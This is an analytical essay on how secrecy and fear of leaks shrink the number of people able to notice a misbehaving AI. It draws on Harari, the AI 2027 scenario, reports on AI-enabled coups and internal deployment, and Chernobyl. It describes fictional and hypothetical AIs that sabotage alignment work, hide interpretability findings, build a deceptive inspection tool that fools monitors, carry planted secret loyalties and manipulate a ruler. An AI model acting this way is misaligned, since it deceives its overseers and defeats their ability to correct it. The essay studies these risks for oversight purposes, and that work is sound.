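# Fear of leaks and the shrinking number of people who understand a ruler's AI systems

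## The argument that fear of leaks leaves nobody to notice a misbehaving AI

A government that relies on AI has secrets to protect, such as what the system can see, how it reaches its judgements and how an enemy might fool it. It usually protects them by letting few people know them. But those people are also the best placed to notice when the AI misbehaves, so a ruler who keeps cutting their number may end up with nobody who would notice or speak up. This worry combines two older subjects, why autocrats receive bad information and how AI systems come to do things their makers did not intend.

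In a hypothetical one-party state, the president relies on a single AI system. It reads phone records and camera feeds and gives every official a disloyalty score. It also writes the president's morning briefing, recommends whom to promote, and passes orders to the police and drone units. Similar surveillance exists in Iran, where the government uses facial recognition to catch women who drive without a hijab and punish them, for example by confiscating the car, according to the historian Yuval Noah Harari in an interview in SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*. Forty people understand the president's system well enough to explain its results. Then a foreign newspaper publishes a description of the scoring method, and the president concludes that one of the forty leaked it.

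Security services use the term "insider threat" for the danger that someone with legitimate access will leak, steal or sabotage. The president imposes two standard defences, both of them old. Under a need-to-know rule, people get secret information only if their own task requires it. Compartments are sealed parts of a secret project whose members may not share what they know with the rest. The president also dismisses a dozen people whose loyalty he doubts.

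The system also has a fault that nobody has found. In its training data, officials who complained about their scores often turned out to be disloyal, so the AI now treats any complaint about the scoring as a sign of treason. This is misalignment: an AI system pursues aims or follows rules that its developers or owners did not intend. Learning a bad rule is enough to make this AI misaligned, even though it has no plot against anyone.

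Whether anyone finds the fault depends on the informed circle, the people who both understand an AI system and can see what it does. The circle excludes a professor abroad who understands such systems but sees nothing of this one, and a police sergeant who sees its orders every day but has no idea what produces them.

### The steps of the argument

1. Everyone who knows how the system works could leak it, for money, from conscience or under pressure.
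2. The ruler cannot tell in advance who will, so he cuts access broadly and removes anyone who looks doubtful.
3. The removed people's work remains. A capable AI can do much of it and will not call a journalist, so the ruler gives the work to the AI instead of hiring.
4. The removed people also used to see how the system behaved, so the informed circle shrinks with each round.
5. A fault now has fewer chances of discovery and tends to last longer.
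6. Meanwhile the AI takes on more work, and the same fault touches more decisions.

In the president's case, the process reinforces itself because an engineer who questions the scores gets a worse score and is removed with the next group of suspects.

Political economists have modelled how dictators trade competence for loyalty when they choose human subordinates. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, a working paper on the theory of autocracy, describes a cycle in which repression lowers the immediate threat to a dictator but raises what he stands to lose later. With more to lose, he puts loyalty ahead of competence when he chooses subordinates, and wrong decisions become likelier. The dictator in the model ends up in a bubble even though he is rational throughout. According to Gehlbach, a political scientist, the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence was Georgy Egorov and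 Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers*. Gehlbach and colleagues later modelled whether a ruler would take on an adviser at all, given that the adviser might attempt a coup. A ruler who hands the work to an AI still has to worry about its loyalty, and he probably cannot inspect the machine himself. The temptation is understandable, because an AI seems to remove the dilemma by offering a good vizier's skill with no visible ambition.

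The argument depends on how far the people who could leak are also the people who could notice a misbehaving AI, and the two groups don't overlap completely. A clerk who copies files can leak a great deal without understanding any of it, and a president who shut out only such clerks would gain security and lose little ability to catch errors. However, the leaker he has most reason to fear is someone who can explain how the scores work, and that person can also tell a wrong score from a right one. Rational fear of leaks therefore leads him to shut out first the people who understand the system best, whose loss does the most damage.

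Having fewer people also doesn't necessarily make a fault last longer. Ten engineers who all trust the same test may all miss the same fault, and then losing nine of them would change little.

Secrecy is partly justified, because an insider could sell the system to a foreign service or train a secret loyalty into it, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its official owners. *AI-enabled coups*, a post summarising a report on how small groups could use AI to seize power, names the leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk here. Its remedies include audits for secret loyalties, and it notes that much the same measures help against AI systems that seize power for themselves. A frightened ruler therefore has a selfish reason to employ more auditors. It is doubtful that he would, because good auditors have to learn the system in depth, and each of them could then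 leak what they learned.

### Three jobs, and three points where a warning can fail

The people the president removes had different ways of noticing problems. An engineer reads the logs, which record what went into the system and what came out, and runs tests. To find the fault in the president's system, she could take one official's file, add a complaint about the scoring to a copy, run both versions and see that the complaint sharply raises the score. A provincial governor has no access to the logs, but knows what the scores should measure and sees their effects. The most careful tax inspectors in the province keep getting arrested, each a few weeks after asking for a correction. An adviser in the capital may have seen neither the logs nor the arrests, but can speak to the president directly and has enough standing to tell him that this morning's briefing is wrong.

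Each of the three knows something the others do not. The engineer can prove that the score jumps but may not know that it leads to arrests. The governor knows about the arrests but cannot tell whether a fault or a policy caused them. Without help from either, the adviser has only a hunch with which to dispute the output of a machine that has a great deal of data. Compartments can therefore do harm even if the president dismisses nobody, because they stop the three from sharing what they know.

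A warning also depends on someone noticing the fault, someone reporting it, and the person with the power to act believing the report. Fear of leaks can prevent any of these. The ruler may have removed the engineer who would have noticed the fault. A governor who has seen what happens to people who complain may be too frightened to report it. An adviser who does report it may not be believed, because a ruler watching for traitors will ask why the adviser wants him to stop trusting the system that finds them.

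Even in states without advanced AI, warnings have failed to reach the top after someone noticed a problem. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace discussed one such case in their 2022 *Foreign Affairs* essay *Spirals of Delusion*, which Vandenbroeck rewords in *Why Artificial Intelligence is the new frontier in China-US competition*. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an internet-based system for reporting disease. When a doctor in Wuhan warned of a SARS-like illness in late 2019, local officials with something to lose punished him and, despite the reporting system, kept news of the outbreak from Beijing until important local political meetings were over.

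Some rulers appear to know that they lose useful information when people keep quiet. The essay also cites a 2013 study's speculation that China's censors were slow to remove online complaints because the leadership learned something useful from them. That counts against any claim that autocrats always cut themselves off from such information. Complaints are less help with a secret AI, though, because while citizens can complain about the bad roads they drive on, hardly anyone outside the informed circle can complain usefully about a scoring rule they have never heard of.

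### What is different about AI

Rulers have long run secret projects, but a shortage of skilled labour used to limit how far they could shrink them. Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. Most of them knew little about the purpose of their work, but the project could not do without the scientists who did. If a leader had dismissed too many of those scientists, the work would have stopped, and the stoppage would have shown that something was wrong. When an AI takes over a removed person's tasks, the work continues and the reports still arrive on time. Nobody is likely to notice the loss of a person who might have found something odd while writing them.

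Hadshar, a researcher who wrote the profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says the same could happen inside AI developers and governments, as AI systems replace more and more employees until very few people hold a great deal of power. She does not treat that outcome as certain, and notes that strong commercial competition, for example, could spread capable AI more widely.

The other difference is that an AI may supply the evidence by which its owner judges it. Reactor inspectors write up their own gauge readings and samples, but the president's AI writes the briefing, summarises its own logs and scores the loyalty of the engineers who test it. Hadshar's profile includes an invented scenario of this kind, in which a classified council oversees all American AI development. A company called Apex holds three of the council's nine seats and provides its security systems, data analysis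 and AI advisers. By 2035, Apex and a second company supply the systems that draft most of the proposals, the models that evaluate the options and the security rules that determine what the other members see. The scenario is about human ambition rather than misalignment, since the AI serves company executives, but the same control over information could just as easily hide a fault that nobody intended.

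A participant in the discussion under *AI-enabled coups* argued that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, because most humans oppose the plan and so cannot serve as a check on the AI. This makes things very easy for a misaligned AI. The participant added that if the AI hands power back to the coup's leader, it was probably well aligned. Another commenter asked why a misaligned AI would stop finding a human figurehead useful on the day of victory. The second view seems safer for a ruler, because a disloyal system that still needed him would show the same long record of obedience as a loyal one.

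A serious objection is that machines could also notice misbehavior, since an AI monitor can read every log and no human team can. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, suggested something close to this in a conversation with Harari that Barmé (2020) published in *Viral Alarm*. Tang proposed that people have several assistants that compare information, so that if one consistently works against a person's interests, the others can warn them. This is attractive to a ruler afraid of leaks because it adds monitoring without adding people who might talk. It works only if the second system does not share the first one's faults. A monitor built from the same model, or trained on the same records of disloyal complainers, would approve the president's scores. Somebody also still has to choose the monitor, understand its alarms and persuade the president to act on them, so the ruler would still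 need a circle of informed people.

### Harari's claim about dictators

Harari has argued since at least 2020 that dictatorships are more vulnerable to AI than democracies are. In the conversation with Tang, he imagined China's Communist Party letting an algorithm appoint its lower-ranking officials. The algorithm tracks all 80 million party members and learns from experience. Soon everyone in the party trusts its choices, though nobody understands them. By the time the leaders become alarmed, the algorithm's appointees already fill the lower ranks. Harari said an algorithm would have to win the trust of millions of people to take over a democracy this way, but only a handful to take over an authoritarian state.

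Harari took the idea further in *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks. SuperSummary's study guide, *Nexus*, quotes his description of dictators as probably "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield". In a later interview with SpotMedia, he reduced the handful to one person, saying an AI need only manipulate "a single paranoid individual". An AI that learned to manipulate an American president would still face Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and campaign groups. Harari argues that subordinates have usually been the greatest danger to autocrats, who kept them in line by fear. Fear does not work on software because, as Robinson writes in the review *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, nobody can send an AI to the gulag.

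Harari's argument concerns the people an AI must win over, whereas the argument from leaks concerns the people who could catch it misbehaving. The ruler's paranoia connects the two. An AI can easily steer a ruler who already suspects his staff by reporting plots, and once he has acted on a few such reports, fewer people are left who could tell him that the next one is false.

But the claim is too simple as a comparison between kinds of government. Democracies run secret programmes too, and a legislature or a court can only check what it knows about. Hadshar's fictional council is an American body, in a country that still has a president. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its largest rival, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal fails. Qureshi, introducing a podcast interview with Hadshar, quotes her doubt that checks and balances which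 evolved at human speed will carry over to vast AI workforces. The weakness Harari attributes to dictatorships may be better understood as a weakness of any programme that very few people know about and no outsider can demand answers about. Democracies have an advantage because they have more such outsiders, but they can lose it when a programme is classified.

The single individual in Harari's argument also has to issue orders that other people carry out. An AI that controls the president controls what he signs, but generals may stall if a decree is mad enough. Disobedient subordinates, usually a problem for an autocrat, then become a form of protection, whose strength depends on how many humans remain in the chain of command. *AI-enabled coups* argues that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, and that advanced AI could remove that reliance. Harari's party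 algorithm avoids the obstacle in another way, by picking the subordinates. The objection is strong in a state where people still drive the tanks and run the ministries, but it weakens with every post that the ruler automates for fear of leaks.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace disagree with Harari about the mechanism. In an essay that MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization, Optimized* previewed in 2022, they disputed his earlier view that AI favours tyranny. They doubted that algorithms can change people's minds much, and thought bad feedback was a greater danger to autocracies. A leader's beliefs shape what the system looks for and how officials interpret its results, so the data reflect his own prejudices. In a democracy, people harmed by a biased system can protest, and sometimes they get it changed. A small, insulated leadership may never hear of the bias. The doubts about persuasion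 were based on video recommendations and targeted advertising, and they do not transfer easily to a conversational AI that briefs one man every morning. The point about feedback has held up better. It also makes the argument from leaks less dependent on the assumption that the AI manipulates people, because a fault can last for years in a system that manipulates nobody if its errors agree with what the ruler already believes.

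Nobody has publicly documented a ruler's AI going wrong in this way. Secrecy might well hide such a case, so the lack of known cases is only weakly reassuring, but it doesn't support the argument either. The available evidence is forecasts (one of them a detailed scenario of advanced AI built in secret), analogies with older secret projects and purges, and recent practice in AI companies and in the governments that test their systems. Any of this evidence bears on the argument only if it is clear who understood the system, why that group was small or shrinking, what its members missed or caught, and what a wider group did or would have done. The last is usually the hardest to establish, because it requires a judgement about people who were not involved.

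## A forecast of advanced AI built in secret by a few dozen people

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that an AI company would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task, and keep it secret for months. He made the case in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from his nonprofit research group, the AI Futures Project. The essay concerns an American company and an elected president, so it applies the argument about leaks to a democracy.

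### Why leaders would tell almost nobody

Kokotajlo guessed that a new capability typically existed inside a company for three to nine months before the public heard of it. He expected leaders to lengthen that delay once an AI could do the company's own research. Publicity could cause an outcry and push rivals to work harder, and leaders might privately worry that somebody would shut them down. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared that Congress would cut off its funding. Because the AI would do much of the research, an AGI project would also need fewer people than earlier secret projects in the industry, such as Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China.

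A few dozen people would then have to find out whether the newest AI was misaligned. A similarly small group of executives and selected officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to act on. Engineers might propose rebuilding the system so that people could follow its high-level thoughts, which would take time and money and make it somewhat less capable. A leader in a hurry could easily reject the proposal by saying that the AI probably isn't thinking anything terrible.

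Most faults in an AI don't stop people from finding and fixing them, but some could lead the AI to hide them. Kokotajlo argues that even one such fault could be catastrophic in a system that is more capable than its makers and has wide access to their computers. He expected hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few.

Kokotajlo expects the project's leaders to tell the president about it, despite wanting secrecy, before an employee can raise the alarm and frighten the White House into stopping the project. They describe a powerful technology that must not fall into Chinese hands, and ask for help with security. Once the president shares the secret, his first thought when an employee goes public will be "Traitor!" The White House can help the company prevent leaks and discredit leakers, and probably no other part of the government could stop the project without the president's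 approval.

The president also lacks the expertise to evaluate the company's safety case, its detailed argument that the system is safe. He could ask outside experts, but each one might leak, so he will want only a few and will end up relying on the company's own judgement.

Under these conditions, Kokotajlo thought the most likely outcome was a misaligned AI that its leaders believed to be aligned, though he was not confident in the argument. The prediction about the president seems the weakest part of the forecast. A president might also fear the company and welcome a whistleblower who gives him grounds to take control of it. Something like this happens in an earlier, longer forecast that Kokotajlo helped write.

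### From 250 insiders to ten votes

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published two weeks before the essay, is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and it has two endings, "race" and "slowdown". OpenBrain's successive AI systems are called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, and the number of people who know about its best system changes several times during the story.

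| Date in the story | Who knows about the newest system | Why the group changes |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 200 employees, 50 officials and several Chinese spies | OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 from the public |
| May 2027 | The same group without some foreigners, political suspects and safety sympathisers | The government demands security clearances |
| October 2027 | Newspaper readers learn that Agent-4 exists | An employee leaks a memo |
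| Later in 2027, slowdown ending only | Several dozen outside researchers join | An oversight committee votes to reassess |
| January 2028, slowdown ending only | Hundreds of alignment researchers | The project needs help to build safer systems |

Few of the original 250 people are assigned to check the AI. Of the 200 employees, 140 work on making it more capable and ten are executives. Ten work on alignment, 15 assess dangerous capabilities, and 25 handle security, monitoring and control. Only five of the 50 officials come from the government's AI Safety Institute. That makes 55 people on a generous count, or ten if only the alignment researchers are included.

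OpenBrain has good reason to fear insiders, since China steals Agent-2 in February with the help of an employee's access rights. The government then requires clearances, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires some people who look risky, including those who sympathise with AI safety and might blow the whistle. Losing them does the project little harm because AI already does so much of the work. The purge removes people who might have noticed a fault but misses a spy, who keeps passing secrets to Beijing for another three months, until the government wiretaps the staff in August.

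Outsiders see little of the secret systems. Britain's AI institute has an agreement to examine models before deployment, but OpenBrain takes deployment to mean release to the public, so the agreement does not cover models the company keeps to itself. Britain and a few other close allies get no access to Agent-3 until August, when the White House gives them limited access to some isolated copies. A group of outside evaluators gets a cheaper, less capable version of Agent-3 a week before its release.

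The small group still finds the problem. In September, Agent-3, which monitors the more capable Agent-4, discovers that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 has been sabotaging that work. Probes of its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover during tasks that don't call for it. The alignment researchers write a memo asking the company to stop using Agent-4. The leaders reply that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent is only two months behind.

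In this story, the warning fails because the leaders do not act on it. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the argument from leaks, in which a shrinking group of insiders fails to notice anything. But the size of the group still matters, because ten researchers and their AI assistants can't turn a suspicion into proof that would persuade a reluctant executive.

When an employee leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, many more people start asking about the technical evidence, which has not changed. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign allies realise that they have had only glimpses of obsolete models. The White House, already worried that OpenBrain has become too powerful, forces it to accept a joint committee of company leaders and government representatives, rather than siding with it against the leaker as Kokotajlo's essay would suggest. The committee hears from the worried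 researchers and from colleagues who disagree with them, but has no assessment from anyone outside the project.

The ten members of the Oversight Committee in "AI 2027" vote 6–4 in both endings, once to keep using Agent-4 and once to slow down. Humanity's survival depends on two people changing sides. Kokotajlo and colleagues may have chosen the numbers for symmetry, but one or two members' temperaments or loyalties can decide the vote of a real committee this small.

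In the race ending, some quick fixes remove the warning signs without correcting the fault. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's own interests. Agent-5 then builds a tool for inspecting AI systems that gives correct results in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. Everyone who relies on the tool therefore makes the same mistake. By then, the few people who still suspect trickery sound like conspiracy theorists. The AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030.

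In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain quickly vets and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that this multiplies the project's expertise by five and reduces groupthink. Since about ten people in the secret group had at least a year's experience in the field, roughly 40 must have joined. The enlarged team isolates saved copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and asks each the same questions about its past research. The copies all say that the work is too complicated for humans, but contradict one another when pressed for details. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down after it emerges that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to read an AI's inner workings and hidden the method so that it could shape its successor.

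The slowdown ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* can't show that 40 more researchers would catch a real Agent-4. In that ending, OpenBrain also cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies used to coordinate, and without that step the interrogation might have failed however many people took part. The writers finished the race ending first, then wrote the slowdown ending because they wanted a more hopeful one. The online version includes a note that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. A later scenario from the same group, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, drops the assumption that Agent-4 would accept being shut down.

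Even in the hopeful ending, the extra people make it possible to catch one dangerous system but cannot keep up with later ones. By April 2028, according to the AI Futures Project, AIs have written most of the tests and most of the safety case for the newest system, and the researchers disagree about whether it is aligned. They have no way to find out in time if they are wrong.

### Keeping a company's own staff in the dark

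A company could be more discreet than OpenBrain about reducing the number of people who know its secret. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers how a company might hide an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that it soon surpasses people in every important field. The company could replace many of its researchers with AI, starting with junior staff, and move them to other teams so that sudden departures don't reveal the secret. AI could monitor every work computer for attempts at whistleblowing and profile employees so that managers could keep likely whistleblowers off sensitive projects. The remaining staff could work in isolated teams with AI assistants that release further information only when a task requires it.

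AI workers make the old defences against leaks, need-to-know rules and compartments, much easier to impose. The post describes a hypothetical researcher on a secret project in North Korea who cannot leave the site, takes frequent lie-detector tests and suspects that the news about other teams is fake. Few organisations can treat skilled people this way without losing much of their work. AI workers need no such coercion, because their owner can record everything they do and erase their memories.

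An employee who did find out might struggle to convince anyone. People who follow the industry have heard many exaggerated claims, and they could dismiss a post announcing an intelligence explosion as more hype. One commenter pointed out that a company could stage false leaks until the public stopped listening. Another thought a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs or internal letters, and the post's author came to think credible warnings were somewhat more feasible than the post had suggested. The leaker in *AI 2027* has such a document, though an employee whom the company has quietly moved to another team probably wouldn't.

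The post concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". Satellites can photograph data centres, companies raise money more easily with a successful public product, and foreign intelligence services would probably notice. These obstacles make it hard to hide that a large AI project exists, but they would do much less to reveal how its newest system behaves, which an outsider needs to know to find a fault.

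*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines the risks of internal deployment, which it defines as making an AI system available only inside the organisation that developed it. Stix and colleagues feared that a company might unknowingly entrust its research to a scheming AI, one that covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The AI could then gain computing resources and influence over later systems before anyone outside knew it existed. Internal deployment could also let a company accumulate enough power to threaten democratic institutions. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders know little about how companies use AI internally, so they could not estimate how often any of this happens.

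OpenBrain's excuse for not showing its models to the British might fail in court. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European laws and proposals, and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release. They recommended that companies test a system for scheming before using it internally, and tell selected government agencies what it can do. They also recommended that companies limit access to people who need it, and have a technical team and a separate board supervise internal use. This is a sensible way to keep the number of users small while keeping oversight. Whether the board could judge independently would depend on who appoints its members and what they can see for themselves.

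### Ten thousand outside researchers

Kokotajlo wanted to go much further. Once an AI reached certain scores on standard tests, its developer would publish the best results of its internal systems. It would also publish a safety case, keep it up to date and let employees criticise it online without prior approval. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get heavily monitored access to every model still in internal use, to look for misalignment. The models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained systems, would stay secret so that terrorists could not run a copy.

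He estimated that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. That range is plausible if brainpower is measured by the number of people, since ten thousand researchers would outnumber 40 insiders by 250 to one. But he proposed access through an API, which lets people send requests to a model on the company's servers. In *AI 2027*, the warning signs came from adding noise to Agent-4 and probing its internal activity. Ordinary API users can't do either. They would probably find many faults in how the model answers questions, but miss some that show only in its internal activity or in the company's own research. To be as well informed as the insiders, at least some of them would need to see records of how the company uses the model.

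Kokotajlo also conceded that the same few people would still make the decisions. But they would have to make them in front of critics who understood the evidence, and an executive could no longer suppress a memo by keeping it inside the company.

The main objection is that openness helps rivals. Published scores show competitors what is possible, may hint at how to achieve it, and help them persuade investors to fund the attempt. Kokotajlo once opposed openness for much the same reason, fearing it would intensify a race that the least careful company might win. He changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China's government would learn of the project whatever the American public knew. Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. Most of the information in a safety case would either be known to such an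 adversary already or not help it go faster.

This is a good answer about China but a weaker one about other American companies, which don't have the Soviet Union's spies and may learn something new from a published result. How much that matters depends on how far the result would speed them up, and on whether the leading company would have used its lead to work on safety. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain does not. In October, the reason to continue is that DeepCent is close behind. A month later, when OpenBrain is further ahead, its leaders ask the president why they should stop while they are winning. If real executives would behave the same way, secrecy would protect a lead that they never use to make the AI safer.

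### The insider who plants a secret loyalty

Secret loyalties give a ruler another reason to limit how many people understand the AI systems. According to the research organisation Forethought's report *AI-enabled coups*, planting a secret loyalty in a prominent system without anyone noticing was very hard in 2025 because it took a lot of technical work. Automation removes that protection, because an executive could replace the engineers with AI that obeys him and order it to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation could then pass the loyalty on until it reached the systems the company supplies to the army.

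The report illustrates this with an invented government project led by Dr Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. Fearing that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon, he orders the AI to make all future systems loyal to him. Outside testers don't detect this hidden loyalty because no other organisation has AI good enough to find it. When the president moves towards war, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

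A smaller project has fewer people who could plant a secret loyalty in the AI systems, but also fewer who could catch someone doing it. These effects do not cancel out, because the project leaders, whom *AI-enabled coups* identifies as the greatest risk, are the last to lose access. A frightened ruler who removes the junior engineers therefore loses many potential witnesses without removing the main suspects.

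Only people who can change how an AI learns can plant a loyalty in it. A ruler could restrict that power to a handful of people, who would have to approve one another's work, and still let many others inspect the model, its training data and the code for planted loyalties. In line with this, Forethought recommends security that holds even against senior executives and testing by several independent groups, though a ruler afraid of leaks would probably resist the testing.

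In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a few executives fantasise about planting secret loyalties in the AI. But the oversight committee lets all its members, their staff and their AI assistants read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI, so no member can secretly ask it for help in plotting against the others. This protects the members from one another but does little for the public, who cannot read the logs and know hardly anything about the committee.

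### How the forecasts look in late 2026

Automation has advanced much as these writers expected. Stix and colleagues noted that Google was using AI to write more than a quarter of its new code, and quoted a March 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI might write 90% of code within three to six months. By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, and those companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. They could probably run a secret project with fewer people than they would have needed in spring 2025.

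OpenAI and Anthropic have remained less closed than OpenBrain. OpenAI has kept secrets from its own employees and searched for leakers, but both companies have let a few outside evaluators work inside them and publish findings. This is more outside access than OpenBrain allowed before its crisis, but far less than giving access to ten thousand researchers.

It is too early to fairly test the most alarming predictions. In the forecast, OpenBrain's secret group forms in January 2027 and the dismissals follow in May, so the absence of a similar purge by December 2026 is little evidence for or against them. In July 2025 the AI Futures Project also added a year and a half to its median estimate of when an AI would be able to do all the coding work of a company's best engineer. That November it added that 2027 had been its single most likely year for AGI, with median estimates somewhat later.

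By July 2026 the group had turned from forecasting to advice. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) until 2040, while forcing AI companies to be more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. The plan relies on a verified agreement between the United States and China, as Rodriguez and Cox explain in their summary. Under such an agreement, executives could no longer justify ignoring their own researchers by citing a rival two months behind.

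## Nuclear secrets kept from the people at the controls: Chernobyl and Oak Ridge

In the AI Futures Project's forecast, a company's researchers find signs of a fault in its AI and the leaders disregard the warning. Soviet physicists had a similar experience after measuring a dangerous fault in their reactors more than two years before the Chernobyl disaster of 26 April 1986. The operators who pressed the emergency stop button that night still had not heard that it could make the power rise.

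The fullest account of who knew what is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7 after the International Atomic Energy Agency safety advisers who wrote it. It updates their 1986 report, which relied on what Soviet scientists chose to tell them, and reprints the findings of a 1991 Soviet commission that examined design records and internal letters.

### How a stop button could raise the power

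A reactor runs on a chain reaction. A neutron splits a uranium atom, which releases heat and more neutrons, and some of those neutrons split more atoms. In the RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, graphite blocks slow the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium. Water flows through the core to carry off heat, and it also absorbs some neutrons. Steam absorbs far fewer, so when the water boils, the power can rise and produce more steam.

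Operators controlled the reaction with 211 rods, most of which slid into the core from above. The upper part of each rod absorbed neutrons. On nearly all the rods, a length of graphite hung below this part and kept water out of the channel when the operators raised the rod.

With a rod fully raised, its 4.5 metres of graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed the lower water out of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, so the reaction sped up at the bottom of the core while the absorbing part of the rod was only starting to enter at the top. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so the graphite took about three seconds to reach the bottom and a rod took 18 seconds to go in completely.

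This was most dangerous when operators had raised nearly all the rods and then dropped them together. Engineers expressed the absorption still available in the core as a number of rods and called it the operating reactivity margin. According to calculations that the Soviet commission cites, pressing the stop button slowed the reaction strongly at a margin of about 30 rods, did little for the first six seconds at 15 rods, and sped up the reaction for the first eight seconds at seven rods.

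### What the experts knew and whom they told

An early warning came on 30 November 1975, when an accident at Leningrad, the first plant with RBMK reactors, released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in one of the channels that hold the fuel. In private, a ministry commission recommended more work on the emergency shutdown system, and the Kurchatov Institute, which managed the science behind the reactor, wanted an additional, faster one. The 1991 investigators took this as proof that the commission's members had blamed the reactor's design. Nobody told the people in charge of running RBMK plants about these recommendations, and the staff at Chernobyl never learned what had really happened at Leningrad.

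Late in 1983, physicists measured the rod effect directly while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's Unit 4, which later exploded. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown at reduced power might speed up the reaction, and that a closer study would probably find other dangerous situations. It proposed redesigning the rods and, until then, limiting how many of them operators could withdraw completely.

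The following February, the institute that had designed the reactor wrote to every RBMK plant that it intended to let operators withdraw at most 150 rods completely and to keep the rest at least half a metre inside the core. This would have been poor protection, since it still allowed a margin as low as three to five rods, but even that limit never reached the operating instructions. The designers didn't change the rods either. The IAEA's advisers concluded that people in the industry widely believed the dangerous conditions would never occur and had apparently forgotten the matter.

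A fair number of people therefore knew, including specialists at two institutes, members of the start-up commissions and presumably whoever opened the letter at each plant, but the shift in the control room did not. One reason they didn't was that the plants were run by the Ministry of Power, while the reactor's design was the responsibility of the ministry behind the Soviet bomb, which had the deliberately dull name of the Ministry for Intermediate Sized Machinery. Until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the ministry responsible for the design, so it was badly placed to judge independently or to make the designers explain themselves to the operators.

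The operating instructions required operators to keep the margin at 26 rods' worth or more in normal running, ask the chief engineer's permission to go lower, and shut down at once if it fell to 15. But the instructions treated the margin as a way to spread the power evenly through a very large core. They did not explain that a low margin also strengthened the feedback from steam and could stop the emergency shutdown from working. The control room had no alarm for a low margin, and a computer 50 metres away took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the figure. The remedy for a low margin was to lower all the rods, which a low margin made dangerous.

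### The night of the accident

On 25 April the crew of Unit 4 began reducing power to test whether a turbine could keep the cooling pumps running while it spun to a stop during a power cut. That morning the margin fell below 15, and they kept the reactor going for hours, against the rules. In the afternoon the controller of the Kiev grid asked them to postpone the test, and the reactor stayed at half power until after 11 at night.

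At 12:28 a.m. the power fell almost to nothing, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, then built up in the core. The crew withdrew more rods to compensate but reached only 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700. They changed the plan on the spot and went ahead.

The test began at 1:23:04. The margin was about eight rods, but nobody in the control room knew. Engineers at another plant worked it out from a magnetic tape after the accident. At 1:23:40 the senior reactor control engineer pressed the emergency button. The Soviet commission never discovered why, since none of the readings called for it. Three seconds later the power passed 530 megawatts, and six seconds after that an alarm indicated a burst fuel channel. The engineer's log records severe shocks and rods that stopped before they reached the bottom. An article in Nuclear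 Engineering International gives estimates of the peak ranging from 140 to 400 times full power.

Experts have disagreed about what started the surge. Water may have begun to boil at the bottom of the core as the pumps slowed, or the rods alone may have caused the surge. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, who went to prison over the accident, rejected the first explanation in another article in Nuclear Engineering International. He wrote that the flow of water had fallen by only 10% and that the automatic regulator had coped. Dyatlov had an interest in blaming the rods, but the Soviet commission also found no rise in power before the engineer pressed the button. The IAEA's advisers thought the answer mattered little, because either weakness could have destroyed the reactor. Either way, nobody had told the crew that a low margin made both dangers worse.

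### How the blame moved away from the operators

Some Soviet experts recognised the cause almost immediately. On 1 May 1986 V. P. Volkov, who led research on RBMK safety at the Kurchatov Institute, told its director that the reactor's design was at fault, not the operators. He then wrote to the country's leaders. In June a scientific council chaired by the same director blamed the accident entirely on staff errors, and Soviet scientists gave essentially the same account at an IAEA meeting in Vienna in August. They did not mention the rods, but they did admit that steam could raise the power, an admission the Los Angeles Times covered in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*.

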